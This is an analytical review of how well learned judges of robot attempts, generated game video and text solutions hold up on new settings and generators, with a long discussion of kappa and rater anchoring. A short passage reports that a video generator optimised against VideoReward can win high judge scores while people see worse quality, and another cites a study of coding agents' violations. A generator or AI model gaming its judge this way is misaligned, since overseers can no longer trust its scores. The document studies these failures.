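Lee and colleagues also used RoboReward 8B to train a real robot on two tasks in new settings, with a type of arm that was in the tuning data. The robot's success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person gave the rewards. Its success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person gave the rewards. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the judge was accurate enough to be useful in new settings.

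### Robometer: new labs and robots

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robometer* that most earlier tests of such judges used robot arms, cameras or scenes from the training data. They therefore recorded several hundred new attempts at three institutions, some with types of robot that their own judge had not trained on.

The judge, Robometer, starts from Qwen3-VL 4B and learns from more than a million recordings. For successful recordings, it learns to estimate how much of the task is complete at each frame. It also learns to pick the better of two attempts, so it can use failed attempts that nobody has scored. Some of the worse attempts are artificial, such as a successful recording with part of the video reversed so the robot seems to undo its work.

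Robometer did no worse in unseen environments by one measure. In videos of successful attempts, the correlation between its progress estimates and elapsed time was 0.92 in familiar environments and 0.94 in unseen ones. But eight of the nine judges compared did better on the unseen set, so it was probably easier by this measure. The measure is also lenient, because a judge that raised its estimate a little with every frame would get a perfect score without understanding the task.

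A harder test is to rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Liang and colleagues measure this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On the unseen set, Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean it ordered 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 and the 8B version 0.47. There is no matching result for familiar environments, because the only failures in the test set for those environments came from simulation.

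Liang and colleagues also trained versions of Robometer with parts of the method removed and tested them on the same unseen set. A version that learned only to estimate progress had a τ of 0.31. Learning to compare attempts raised it to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. The correlation with time stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout, so it did not reflect the improvement. A model not built on a pretrained VLM had a τ of 0.01, no better than random ordering.

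In a separate experiment, Robometer could judge attempts in an environment it hadn't seen, but it did much better after learning from examples there. On RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections that was not in its original training data, it had a τ of 0.436, which rose to 0.786 after further tuning on RoboFAC. If there were no ties, these scores would mean that it put 72% and 89% of pairs in the right order.

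### RoboJev: the same judge before and after tuning

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) compares a tuned judge with its base model on familiar and unseen robots, giving both models the same frames and instructions. The base model, JEV-27B-VL, is an open model already adapted for making decisions. Chen tuned it with LoRA on 52,598 recordings from many labs and robots to produce the judge, RoboJev-27B. The judge receives ten frames from the main camera and the final frame from any other cameras. Its probability of success is calculated from the probabilities it gives to the words "true" and "false".

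The familiar test has 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, in an environment that also supplied training recordings. The unseen test has 459 attempts from the collection that Liang and colleagues recorded. They cover eight combinations of lab, robot and camera that were not in the robot tuning data. Some types of arm, including the SO-101, are familiar, but the labs are new.

| Judge | Input | SO-101, balanced accuracy | Unseen labs, balanced accuracy | SO-101, AUROC | Unseen labs, AUROC |
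|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | ten frames and final views | 95.2% | 78.2% | 0.993 | 0.890 |
| JEV-27B-VL (base model) | ten frames and final views | 88.1% | 79.4% | 0.979 | 0.900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | four frames | 93.3% | 77.8% | 0.987 | 0.862 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | four frames | 92.8% | 79.1% | 0.989 | 0.865 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | four frames | 91.9% | 73.9% | 0.978 | 0.861 |
| Robometer-4B | whole video | 67.7% | 59.8% | 0.777 | 0.818 |

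Tuning raised balanced accuracy on the SO-101 by 7.1 points (95% interval 3.0 to 11.5). There was no such gain on the unseen labs, where RoboJev's AUROC was 0.009 lower than the base model's (interval from 0.022 lower to 0.003 higher). That result is consistent with a small loss or no change, and a useful gain is very unlikely.

RoboJev's balanced accuracy fell by 17 points between the two tests, but unfamiliarity can't explain the whole drop. GPT-6 Astra's fell by 15.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 18, although Chen had tuned neither on the SO-101. The unseen videos are evidently harder to judge. They include tasks such as stirring and folding, where success is less obvious than in putting a ring on a peg. This difference in difficulty doesn't affect the comparison between RoboJev and the base model, because both judged the same videos. The frontier models' scores are less comparable with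 RoboJev's, since those models received fewer frames and no views from other cameras.

RoboJev's calibration also got worse, with an error of 0.032 on the SO-101 and 0.148 in the unseen labs, where its predicted probabilities were off by about 15 points on average. It often underestimated the chance of success, so a user who kept the usual cut-off of 0.5 could reject many real successes. Robometer seems to have a similar problem on these videos. It ranks attempts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.818, but its balanced accuracy at the chosen cut-off is only 59.8%.

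Tuning might have done more harm without a safeguard that Chen calls anchoring. For each training example, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q) + a\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_0 \,\|\, q).$$

The first term penalises the tuned model's prediction q for being far from the correct label y, with w as the weight of the example. The second penalises q for moving away from q₀, the base model's prediction. If the base model predicts a 70% chance of success for an attempt, the second penalty is about 0.006 when the tuned model predicts 75% and about 0.32 when it predicts 95%. Chen sets a to 1 for recordings from research datasets and to 0 for the SO-101 and hobbyists' recordings, so the judge can change freely on the latter two while staying close to the base model on the research datasets.

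The AUROC on unseen labs was 0.890 with anchoring and 0.847 without it. Chen trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

An older, four-billion-parameter version of RoboJev offers further evidence that tuning can damage transfer. Chen tested it with the LoRA correction at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% strength. On the familiar SO-101 robot, the AUROC rose from 0.950 at 25% to 0.978 at 50%, then stayed level. On the unseen labs, it fell with each increase in strength, from 0.820 to 0.792, 0.773 and 0.750.

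Chen also tested RoboJev on 135 videos that hobbyists had shared online. It labelled 93.3% correctly, with a calibration error of only 0.027. The training data included nothing from the people who recorded these videos, but it did include thousands of similar recordings by others. The test was also easier than ordinary use, because Chen left out another 65 videos whose outcome was unclear.

These results have several limits. Chen looked at the test sets while developing the judge, which could have inflated its scores somewhat. The intervals account for chance differences between attempts but not between labs, and one of the eight unseen groups supplied 218 of the 459 attempts. A single person labelled the hobbyists' videos. Some of the test videos may also have been in the base model's pretraining data.

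### Why UNIVERSE kept its accuracy and RoboJev lost its gain

In Chen's results, the benefit of tuning shrinks as the shift gets larger. Over all the SO-101 attempts, RoboJev beat the base model by 7.1 points of balanced accuracy. On the 80 attempts that involved two tasks absent from the robot tuning data, RoboJev scored 92.5% and the base model 91.25%, a difference of one attempt. In unseen labs, RoboJev scored 1.2 points lower than the base model. The sample of new tasks is small, but it suggests that much of the benefit disappears when the tasks are new, even if the robot and lab stay the same.

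UNIVERSE, by contrast, kept most of its accuracy on new maps, partly because the shift was smaller and partly because the judges had to learn different things from tuning. PaliGemma 2, the base model of UNIVERSE, could name almost none of the game's characters, so nearly all of UNIVERSE's skill at naming them must have come from tuning. The same characters appear on every map, so what it learned on Skygarden remained useful.

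Before tuning, JEV-27B-VL could already tell most successful robot attempts from failures. Tuning raised its AUROC on the SO-101 by only 0.014, which means it ranked the attempts slightly better. Much of the 7.1-point gain in balanced accuracy therefore probably came from shifting its probabilities relative to the 0.5 cut-off. The worse calibration in unseen labs suggests that this adjustment was specific to the familiar setting.

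If this explanation is right, UNIVERSE would do much worse on a different game. The names of *Bleeding Edge* characters would be useless there, and so would "mounting hoverboard" if the game had no hoverboards. UNIVERSE might still recognise a jump. Hendriksen and colleagues tested only one game and describe generalisation beyond simulated environments as an open challenge.

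## What happens when rollouts are worse or better than the judge's training data?

UNIVERSE lost little accuracy on new maps but much more on Skygarden itself when a weaker world model generated the clips. The table gives its accuracy on Skygarden, in percent, for real gameplay and for rollouts from the two versions of WHAM.

| Source of the clips | Action, binary | Action, multiple-choice | Action, open-ended | Character, binary | Character, multiple-choice | Character, open-ended |
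|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gameplay | 93.0 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 94.2 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| WHAM-1.6B | 98.3 | 51.7 | 75.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 93.3 |
| WHAM-140M | 92.9 | 35.7 | 41.1 | 85.7 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

Only the two WHAM rows are directly comparable, because the scoring of real gameplay was stricter.

### A weaker generator on a familiar map

Averaged over the three question formats, UNIVERSE's accuracy on rollouts from WHAM-1.6B was 75.0% for actions and 90.0% for characters. On rollouts from WHAM-140M, it was 56.6% for actions and 52.4% for characters. These drops of 18 and 38 points are far larger than the average drop from changing maps, which was 1.5 points for actions and zero for characters. Even on map G, where UNIVERSE did worst on actions, its accuracy on them fell by only nine points.

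A loss like this can distort a comparison between world models. Suppose two models each follow 80% of their commands. A user asks the judge what the character does in each clip and counts how often the answer matches the command. If the judge is right about 75% of the clips from one model, roughly 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of that model's clips will match. If it is right about only 41% of the clips from the other, roughly 33% will match. The user would conclude that the second model is much worse at following commands, although the two are equally good.

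The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the format of the question. When UNIVERSE had to name the character in a WHAM-140M clip without any options, it was right for 17 of the 28 clips that the raters could assess. When the question listed all 13 names, it was right for only 3, and random guessing would get about two. The frames were the same both times, so at least 14 of the errors with the list were on clips that had enough detail for the judge to recognise the character.

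The training mix may explain this. Multiple-choice questions about characters made up only 1% of UNIVERSE's training questions (5% of the 20% that concerned characters). That was enough for 97% accuracy on real footage, but a skill learned from so few examples may be the first to fail when image quality drops. This is a guess, and Hendriksen and colleagues don't discuss the gap between the two formats.

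### Is low resolution the cause?

Hendriksen and colleagues think frame resolution is the likely cause. WHAM-140M's frames are only 128 pixels square and often look blurred once enlarged to UNIVERSE's input size. Each of the 256 patches in the judge's vision encoder then contains the detail of only 8 × 8 = 64 generated pixels, compared with about 211 for WHAM-1.6B. At the lower resolution, small costume details and the gap between a character's feet and the ground could easily disappear.

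This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, and the two generators differ in other ways. WHAM-140M is much smaller, and it trained for half as many steps and on only one map. A smaller model might draw characters whose bodies lose their shape, or movements that fall between two of the eight actions, and higher resolution would not fix those errors. Training on one map could have helped WHAM-140M, though, since the study tested it only on that map.

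Researchers could isolate the effect of resolution by shrinking the WHAM-1.6B clips to 128 by 128 pixels, enlarging them again, and asking UNIVERSE the same questions. The generator, events and correct answers would stay the same. If accuracy fell to about 57% on actions and 52% on characters, low resolution would be enough to explain the loss. If it stayed near 75% and 90%, the cause would have to be something else in the smaller model's output.

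A version of this test using the real validation clips would take even less work, because they already have answers. Researchers could also pass real clips through WHAM-140M's image tokeniser, which compresses each frame into tokens and turns the tokens back into a picture. This would add compression damage but no mistakes about how characters move, because the model wouldn't generate anything new.

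The best way to improve the judge would depend on the result. If blur is the problem, developers could add blurred copies of the training clips, which are easy to make. If the problem is misshapen characters and ambiguous movements, developers would need generated clips with answers from people.

### Real and generated footage of the same map

UNIVERSE also did worse on WHAM-1.6B's clips than on real gameplay, though not in every format. Its accuracy on actions fell by 37 points on multiple-choice questions and 15 on open-ended ones, but rose by 5 on yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy on characters fell by 14, 5 and 1 points respectively.

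The raters' leniency and the removal of confusing rollouts should both have raised the scores on generated video, so the true drop in accuracy is probably larger than the measured one. If only fully correct answers count, accuracy on actions falls further, to 46.7% on multiple-choice questions and 73.3% on open-ended ones.

The 30 generated clips could also have been harder to judge for reasons unrelated to how they look. For example, they may include fewer examples of the most common action and more jumps, which are hard to tell apart. The study doesn't report the mix of actions.

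A paired test would be more informative. Each rollout continued a real recording, so footage of what happened next probably exists. The same raters could grade the judge's answers about the real and generated versions of each moment. Any difference in accuracy would then come from the generated video, except where the world model did not follow the command and so showed a different action.

UNIVERSE's training footage was sharper and more coherent than anything either world model produced, so these comparisons cover only rollouts worse than the training data. For text judges, there is evidence in both directions.

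### Text judges on weaker and stronger generators

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a judge tuned on today's models can assess future models, and whether a judge tuned on newer models can still assess older ones. The judges are built from large language models (LLMs) and read text instead of watching video.

Their main test used DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. They sampled 20 solutions to each problem from each of nine language models. The models fell into two groups, which the researchers call weak and strong. The weak models were older or smaller and solved 17% to 26% of the problems on average. The strong models were newer or larger and solved 42% to 50%.

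For each item, the judge saw a problem and two solutions by the same model, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one. It saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The weak and strong sets used the same problems, so differences between problems couldn't affect the comparison.

The researchers tuned three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) with three training recipes. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the judge to imitate good judgments, here written by GPT-4o. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of good and bad judgments, making the good one more probable relative to the bad one. The third recipe combines the two. The next table shows scores in percent on problems absent from training, averaged over base models and recipes.

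| Judge | Weak generators' solutions | Strong generators' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 35.1 | 31.6 |
| Tuned on weak generators | 54.5 | 50.9 |
| Tuned on strong generators | 53.4 | 55.0 |

Judges tuned on weak generators' solutions were 3.6 points less accurate on strong generators' solutions, and all nine of them lost accuracy. Most of the drop probably reflects harder pairs, because the untuned models, which had no tuning data to generalise from, also scored 3.5 points lower on the strong generators' solutions. A strong model's wrong solution is likely to contain a subtler mistake than a weak model's. Singh and colleagues instead take the drop as evidence that the tuned judges fail to generalise.

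Comparing different judges on the same solutions avoids this problem. Judges tuned on strong generators scored 4.1 points higher than those tuned on weak ones when assessing strong generators' solutions, and only 1.1 points lower when assessing weak generators' solutions. The mismatch therefore hurt judges more when solutions came from stronger generators than the ones they were tuned on than when solutions came from weaker ones.

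The pattern was similar on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where the researchers tuned two of the three base models. Judges tuned on answers from strong generators instead of weak ones were an average of 2.7 points more accurate on strong generators' answers, and 0.7 points more accurate even on weak generators' answers.

Singh and colleagues' raw scores don't show that larger judges benefit more from newer training data. Under DPO alone, Llama-3.1-8B gained 7.0 points, Mistral-24B 4.4 and Ministral-8B 4.3. Singh and colleagues write that the largest judge gained the most under DPO, at 7.6 points, but their table lists that gain for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe.

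Updating an old judge helped less than training a new one. The researchers took the judges tuned with DPO on weak generators' solutions and trained them for one more pass on strong generators' solutions. On new problems from the strong set, this raised accuracy by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, and left it unchanged for Ministral-8B. All three were still more than three points behind judges tuned on strong generators' solutions from the start.

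New problems affected these text judges slightly more than new generators did. Judges tuned and tested on strong generators scored 5.1 points lower on unseen problems than on new solutions to problems from their training data. The untuned models scored about the same on both sets, so the new problems were no harder. In UNIVERSE, by contrast, a change of generator lowered scores far more than a change of map did.

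### Why weak video was harder to judge than weak text

UNIVERSE was tuned on real gameplay and did badly on WHAM-140M's clips. This contrasts with the text results, which suggest that a judge tuned on high-quality examples can handle worse ones.

One possible explanation is that poor video, unlike poor text, can lack evidence the judge needs. A competent judge can find a weak language model's mistake in a proof because the faulty line is still readable. But if a weak world model blurs a character's feet, the frames may no longer show whether the character jumped.

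If this is right, a judge should have much less trouble with a world model that generates sharp clips but often disobeys commands, because the failures would be easy to see. The judge could remain accurate even as the generator gets worse at following commands, as long as the picture stays clear. Nobody can check this with the two WHAM models, because the study doesn't report how often each obeyed its commands.

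The frames still contained some useful information that the judge didn't use reliably, so missing evidence can't be the only reason. The raters could settle on a grade for 28 of the 30 WHAM-140M clips, and UNIVERSE recognised 17 characters before failing the multiple-choice version of the question.

The two studies also differ in ways that would make the text judges look steadier. Each text judge compared a correct solution with an incorrect one by the same model, whereas UNIVERSE had to describe a single clip without a better or worse version to compare it with. Singh and colleagues also dropped every problem that a generator solved in all 20 attempts or in none.

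The video research also lacks the text study's clean comparison, because nobody has tuned a version of UNIVERSE on clips from WHAM-140M and tested it on new clips from that model. If that version also scored about 57% on actions, the clips themselves would be hard to judge. A much higher score would mean that the original UNIVERSE did poorly because it wasn't trained on such clips.

### Video judges on generators they had not seen

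*WorldSimBench* (Qin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this question. It fine-tuned several video generators to produce clips of Minecraft, driving and robot arms. People then scored the clips on criteria such as whether objects moved along sensible paths. The study used the resulting 35,701 examples to tune a judge based on Flash-VStream, a VLM for video.

To test the judge on unseen generators, Qin and colleagues tuned it on clips from all but one generator, then tested it on clips from the one they had left out. They did this once with OpenSora left out and once with Lavie. They also tested GPT-4o, which they had not tuned, on the same clips, and its results give some idea of how hard the clips were.

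In Minecraft, where each clip got one of two scores, the judge agreed with people 89.4% of the time when its tuning data covered every generator. When one generator was left out of the tuning data, agreement on that generator's clips was 71.6% for OpenSora and 87.9% for Lavie. GPT-4o scored 72.8% on the general test, 66.5% on OpenSora and 78.5% on Lavie. OpenSora's clips seem to have been somewhat harder to judge, but the tuned judge's score fell 18 points on them, compared with six for GPT-4o. The tuned judge's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 17 points on the general test to five on OpenSora and nine on Lavie.

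Results in the other settings were mixed. For driving, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's fell from 0.60 to 0.34 on OpenSora and 0.49 on Lavie. For robot arms, it stayed about the same, at 0.43 on the general test, 0.47 on OpenSora and 0.44 on Lavie. Correlations are hard to compare between generators. If nearly all of a generator's clips are good, their scores vary little, and the correlation can fall even if the judge's typical error is no larger.

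These tests seem to have been very small. On the OpenSora Minecraft clips, the accuracies for individual criteria include 60%, 70%, 90% and 22.2%, which suggests about ten clips per criterion. The 22.2%, for sensible movement paths, accounts for much of the overall drop and probably means that the tuned judge was right about two clips out of nine. GPT-4o was right about all of them, but on speed of movement it got every clip wrong and the tuned judge got every clip right. The study shows that a tuned judge can keep some of its advantage on an unseen generator, but its figures are too noisy to show how much.

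### Judges trained on older video generators

Video generators improved quickly in 2024, so researchers could test older judges on better videos. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared four judges that score videos made from text prompts. Developers use these judges, called reward models, to evaluate and train generators.

The older test, GenAI-Bench, contains two-second clips from generators that predate Sora, the video model OpenAI announced in 2024. The newer test, VideoGen-RewardBench, has about 26,500 pairs of videos from more recent generators. In both, the judge has to pick the video people preferred. The table leaves out pairs that people rated as ties, so random guessing would score about 50%.

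| Judge | Older generators | Newer generators |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% |
| LiFT | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% |

The first three judges learned mainly from ratings of early, low-resolution clips. VideoScore did well on such clips, but on newer ones it predicted which video people preferred no better than chance. When the test included ties, it still matched the random baseline almost exactly, both overall and for visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt.

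Liu and colleagues suggest that judges trained on old clips penalise glitches that newer generators rarely produce and miss the finer details that now separate good videos from bad ones. This fits VideoScore's results. But VisionReward lost only five points and LiFT only one, though LiFT wasn't very accurate to begin with. So old training data alone doesn't make a judge useless on better videos, and how developers build and train it must matter too.

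VideoReward, the judge that Liu and colleagues trained, did equally well on both tests, which they interpret as robust generalisation across generations of video models. However, its training data included clips from both generations. Six of the 12 generators used were older models, which supplied about 18% of the videos in the annotated pairs. VideoReward's steady accuracy therefore mostly shows the benefit of varied training data.

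Newer judges can still handle older videos, as the text study's results suggest. *Think, then Score* (2026) reports that DeScore, which reasons about a video before scoring it, chose correctly in 76.5% of the untied pairs in GenAI-Bench. That is higher than the accuracy of any of the four judges in the table, though DeScore's different design may explain the gain.

A high average can also hide errors that favour particular generators. *IsoVRBench* (2026) compared VideoReward's verdicts with people's on videos from four generators, two of which had supplied some of VideoReward's training data. Kling was one of those two, while Sora was absent from the training data. People preferred Kling's videos in 64.6% of comparisons and Sora's nearly as often, in 61.9%, but VideoReward's scores implied 70.9% for Kling and 47.9% for Sora.

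VideoReward overrated both familiar generators and underrated both unfamiliar ones. With four generators, this pattern would occur by chance one time in eight, so it is weak evidence of a general bias towards familiar generators. Another judge, which the researchers trained without human ratings, also favoured Kling over Sora more than people did. The difference was about eight points, compared with 20 for VideoReward. Some of Kling's advantage may therefore come from qualities of its videos that automatic judges tend to score highly.

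None of these results shows how judges perform on the best current video. *RewardVerse* (2026) still uses VideoGen-RewardBench to test whether a new judge transfers to outside data, but the benchmark's "modern" videos come from generators released before 2025.

A generator's output can also move away from a judge's training data when developers use that judge to improve the generator. Liu and colleagues trained a video generator on VideoReward's preferences with two versions of the same method. VideoReward scored the new videos higher than the original generator's for visual quality in 88% of cases with the first version and 93% with the second. On VBench, a separate set of automatic measures, the generator's total score fell from 83.2 to 80.9 with the first version and rose slightly to 83.4 with the second. Liu and colleagues warn that such a judge may keep giving high scores while people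 see a marked decline in quality.

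## What does agreement with humans measure, and does it hold?

UNIVERSE's accuracy figures on generated video all depend on people's ratings. Hendriksen and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from these ratings, that their human studies "confirm strong alignment with human judgments". In a workshop abstract, they say only that an accompanying study explored such alignment.

"Agreement with humans" could refer to three quantities. Judge-human agreement is how closely the judge's answers match answers that people gave independently. Rater agreement is how closely two people's ratings match. Acceptance is the share of the judge's answers that people approve after seeing them.

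*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) measures agreement between LLM judges and humans on text. Three LLM judges assessed chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, on criteria such as whether a reply validated a delusion. Cohen's kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

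Nobody has reported how well UNIVERSE's answers match people's independent answers on any of the seven maps. The study's graded accuracy measures whether raters accepted UNIVERSE's answers, and its kappa measures how much the raters agreed with each other.

### How kappa depends on label frequency

Suppose two raters each mark 100 of a judge's answers as correct or incorrect, and their marks match on 90. Some of these matches would occur even if neither rater had watched the clips. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

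$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here p_o is the observed share of matches, and p_e is the share expected if each rater marked items "correct" at random, at their own overall rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

If two raters disagree about ten of 100 answers, their observed agreement is 0.9. If both accept half of the answers, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.80. If both accept 90%, p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

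The difference can be even larger. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses two examiners who rated 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53. They agreed on "yes" for 52 eyes and on "no" for one, which gave a kappa of 0.18. With the same seven disagreements but 27 matches on "yes" and 26 on "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

Kappa values from different maps are therefore hard to compare. On a map where the judge does well, raters accept nearly everything, and kappa can fall even if they disagree no more often than on other maps.

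Some researchers avoid kappa for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out for test sets with deliberately uneven labels and reports raw agreement and two alternatives. One of these, PABAK, rescales raw agreement to 2p_o − 1 when there are two labels, so it is 0.80 in both of the 90% examples. Like raw agreement, it doesn't show whether the raters agreed about the rare cases.

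A low kappa can also reflect real errors by the judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared LLM judges with people in spotting violations by coding agents. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation but about zero on two rare types, which the paper attributes largely to their rarity. However, rarity alone doesn't force kappa to zero. If people flag two cases in 100 and the judge flags the same two, kappa is 1. If the judge flags two different cases, it has missed every violation that people flagged, and kappa is −0.02 even though raw agreement is still 96%.

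Hendriksen and colleagues give only the kappas. The best solution is to publish the counts behind them, including how often both raters accepted an answer, both rejected it, or disagreed.

### What the UNIVERSE kappas show

For each set of clips, the table lists the kappa and the average share of UNIVERSE's answers that were fully correct in the final ratings. The last column is a rough estimate of raw agreement, calculated from the other two columns. It treats each rating as either "fully correct" or not, and it assumes that both raters chose "fully correct" about as often as it appears in the final ratings.

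| Clips | Kappa between raters | Answers rated fully correct | Estimated raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHAM-140M, map A (Skygarden) | 0.79 | 53% | 90% |
| WHAM-1.6B, map A (Skygarden) | 0.91 | 81% | 97% |
| WHAM-1.6B, map B | 0.67 | 83% | 91% |
| WHAM-1.6B, map C | 0.74 | 87% | 94% |
| WHAM-1.6B, map D | 0.87 | 84% | 97% |
| WHAM-1.6B, map E | 0.67 | 90% | 94% |
| WHAM-1.6B, map F | 0.61 | 81% | 88% |
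| WHAM-1.6B, map G | 0.59 | 78% | 86% |

The mean kappa is 0.73, which Hendriksen and colleagues call substantial. They take the kappas as evidence that UNIVERSE "remains aligned with human judgments" on new maps. But the kappas measure whether two people gave the judge's answers the same marks, so they can be high even if both people marked many of those answers wrong.

Acceptance is the evidence about how well the judge performs, while kappa helps to show how reliable the ratings behind that evidence are. The study's results show the difference. UNIVERSE did worst on WHAM-140M's clips, where only about half of its answers were fully correct, yet the kappa there was the third highest of the eight. It did best on map E, where the kappa was only 0.67.

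The word "substantial" adds little. On Landis and Koch's scale it means 0.61 to 0.80, so map F qualifies and map G, at 0.59, doesn't. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* points out that Landis and Koch described their own benchmarks as arbitrary.

Label frequency affects some of these comparisons. The raters had a higher kappa on WHAM-140M's clips than on map E, but they probably agreed on a smaller share of answers. Label frequency can't explain the fall in kappa from 0.91 on Skygarden to 0.59 on map G, because the share of fully correct answers was almost the same on both maps. The raters probably disagreed on roughly 3% of answers on Skygarden and 14% on map G.

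The paper doesn't make clear how many answers each kappa is based on, which affects how much weight this fall deserves. It lists between 24 and 30 "valid QA pairs" for each set of clips, although each set has 180 pairs of questions and answers. The listed numbers almost certainly count clips, because the accuracy figures imply 28 or 30 usable answers for each of the six questions. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Skygarden and map G if each kappa comes from about 180 answers, but it could if each comes from about 30.

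### What a less firm reference does to accuracy

Random rating mistakes usually make a good judge look worse. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time on both maps, and the two raters make random, independent mistakes. Disagreement on 14% of answers would mean that each rater gets about 7.5% wrong on map G. Disagreement on 3% would mean about 1.5% on Skygarden. Measured against one rater's marks, the judge would then score about 75.5% on map G and 79% on Skygarden instead of 80%.

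If the third rater, who settled such disagreements, also made random mistakes about as often, the score on map G would recover to about 79%. This rating noise therefore has little effect on the final figures and is far too small to explain UNIVERSE's 30-point drop on yes-or-no action questions on map G.

Mistakes that raters share are more serious because they create no disagreement. If both raters accept a wrong answer because it sounds plausible, kappa doesn't fall and the third rater never sees the case. A judge that is right 80% of the time would score 86% if the raters accepted 30% of its wrong answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes a similar problem in LLM judges, which can give almost the same verdicts every time while strongly favouring whichever answer is in a certain position.

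### Seeing the judge's answer first

The raters saw UNIVERSE's answer before giving a verdict, which made them more likely to share its mistakes. People's judgments tend to move towards a value they have already seen, an effect called anchoring.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured this effect in trained annotators who marked the grammatical structure of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one annotator worked from scratch and a second corrected the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different automatic parser, without being told where it came from. This produced three versions of the "correct" answers.

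Both parsers scored about 82% against the human version, which began with a person's work. One parser scored 89% and the other 88% against the corrected versions of their own output. Each parser also outscored the other on the version made from its own output. A fifth annotator, who didn't know the sources, preferred the human version in 57% to 64% of the cases where it differed from a parser-based one. The higher scores therefore came at least partly from parser mistakes that the reviewers had left uncorrected.

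These annotators had months of experience, so expertise doesn't remove the effect. On average, anchoring hid about 36% of the parsers' errors. If it hid the same share of UNIVERSE's errors, the judge's true accuracy on actions in Skygarden would be about 61% instead of 75%. This is only an illustration, because the reviewers had to check several details for every word, which makes errors easy to miss, while UNIVERSE's raters checked one short answer at a time.

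Other studies found mixed evidence of anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found it among crowdworkers who saw an LLM's suggested labels, but left open whether experts would resist it better. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators questioned an LLM's labels at first but grew more comfortable with them over time. The students in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions. Anchoring is therefore likely in the UNIVERSE study, but its size is unknown.

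Anchoring may also have varied by map. A rater has less reason to reject the answer on the slide when the clip is ambiguous, and map G's clips were probably more ambiguous than Skygarden's. Anchoring could therefore have hidden part of a real loss of accuracy on map G.

### Other weaknesses in the procedure

Some of the study's authors served as the raters. Hendriksen and colleagues say the task requires familiarity with the game, which is reasonable, since a newcomer couldn't tell 13 characters apart. But people who helped build a judge may unintentionally favor it. Experienced players or staff at the game's studio could have supplied the same knowledge without that interest in the result.

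Each slide also showed all six questions and answers for a clip. If UNIVERSE answered "mounting hoverboard" to both the multiple-choice and the open-ended question, each answer would seem to support the other. The six ratings are therefore less independent than they would be if each question were shown separately.

Dropping unclear cases had little effect on accuracy. The third rater seems to have settled every unclear case for WHAM-1.6B, and two of the 30 clips for WHAM-140M remained unrated. Counting those two as failures would lower the judge's score on open-ended action questions from 41.1% to 38.3%. The effect on kappa may be larger, because the calculation left out answers that either rater had marked unclear, and people are most likely to disagree about those.

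The paper is also inconsistent about the number of raters. Most of it describes two raters per answer, with a third stepping in when needed, but elsewhere it reports that three annotators rated each of the 1,440 answers, for a total of 4,320 ratings. The published kappas compare only the two primary raters either way. If three people did rate every answer, the paper leaves out useful evidence about how well the third agreed with the other two.

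### Describing a clip and checking that it obeyed

The raters judged whether an answer described what the clip showed. They were told to rely only on visible content and didn't have to compare the clip with the controller inputs that produced it. UNIVERSE could therefore score 100% on a world model's clips even if none of them matched the controller inputs.

The judge's mistakes also affect the user's comparison of its answers with the commands. Suppose 80 of 100 clips show the commanded action, and the judge correctly describes 75% of both the successes and the failures. It names the commanded action in 60 of the 80 successes, so its sensitivity is 75%. It also describes 15 of the 20 failures correctly, so the comparison flags those 15. The other five pass only if the judge mistakenly names the commanded action, so the specificity is between 75% and 100%.

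This calculation assumes that failures are as easy to describe as successes, which the study didn't test. A half-finished jump may be much harder to name than a clean one, and a judge that called the half-finished one a jump would count a failure as a success.

The answer categories also limit what a comparison can detect. UNIVERSE has labels for jumping up, down and on the level, but none for jumping left, so it can't confirm that a character jumped left. The raters' definition of "mounting hoverboard" included a character already riding one, so a clip could fit it even if the character never got on as commanded.

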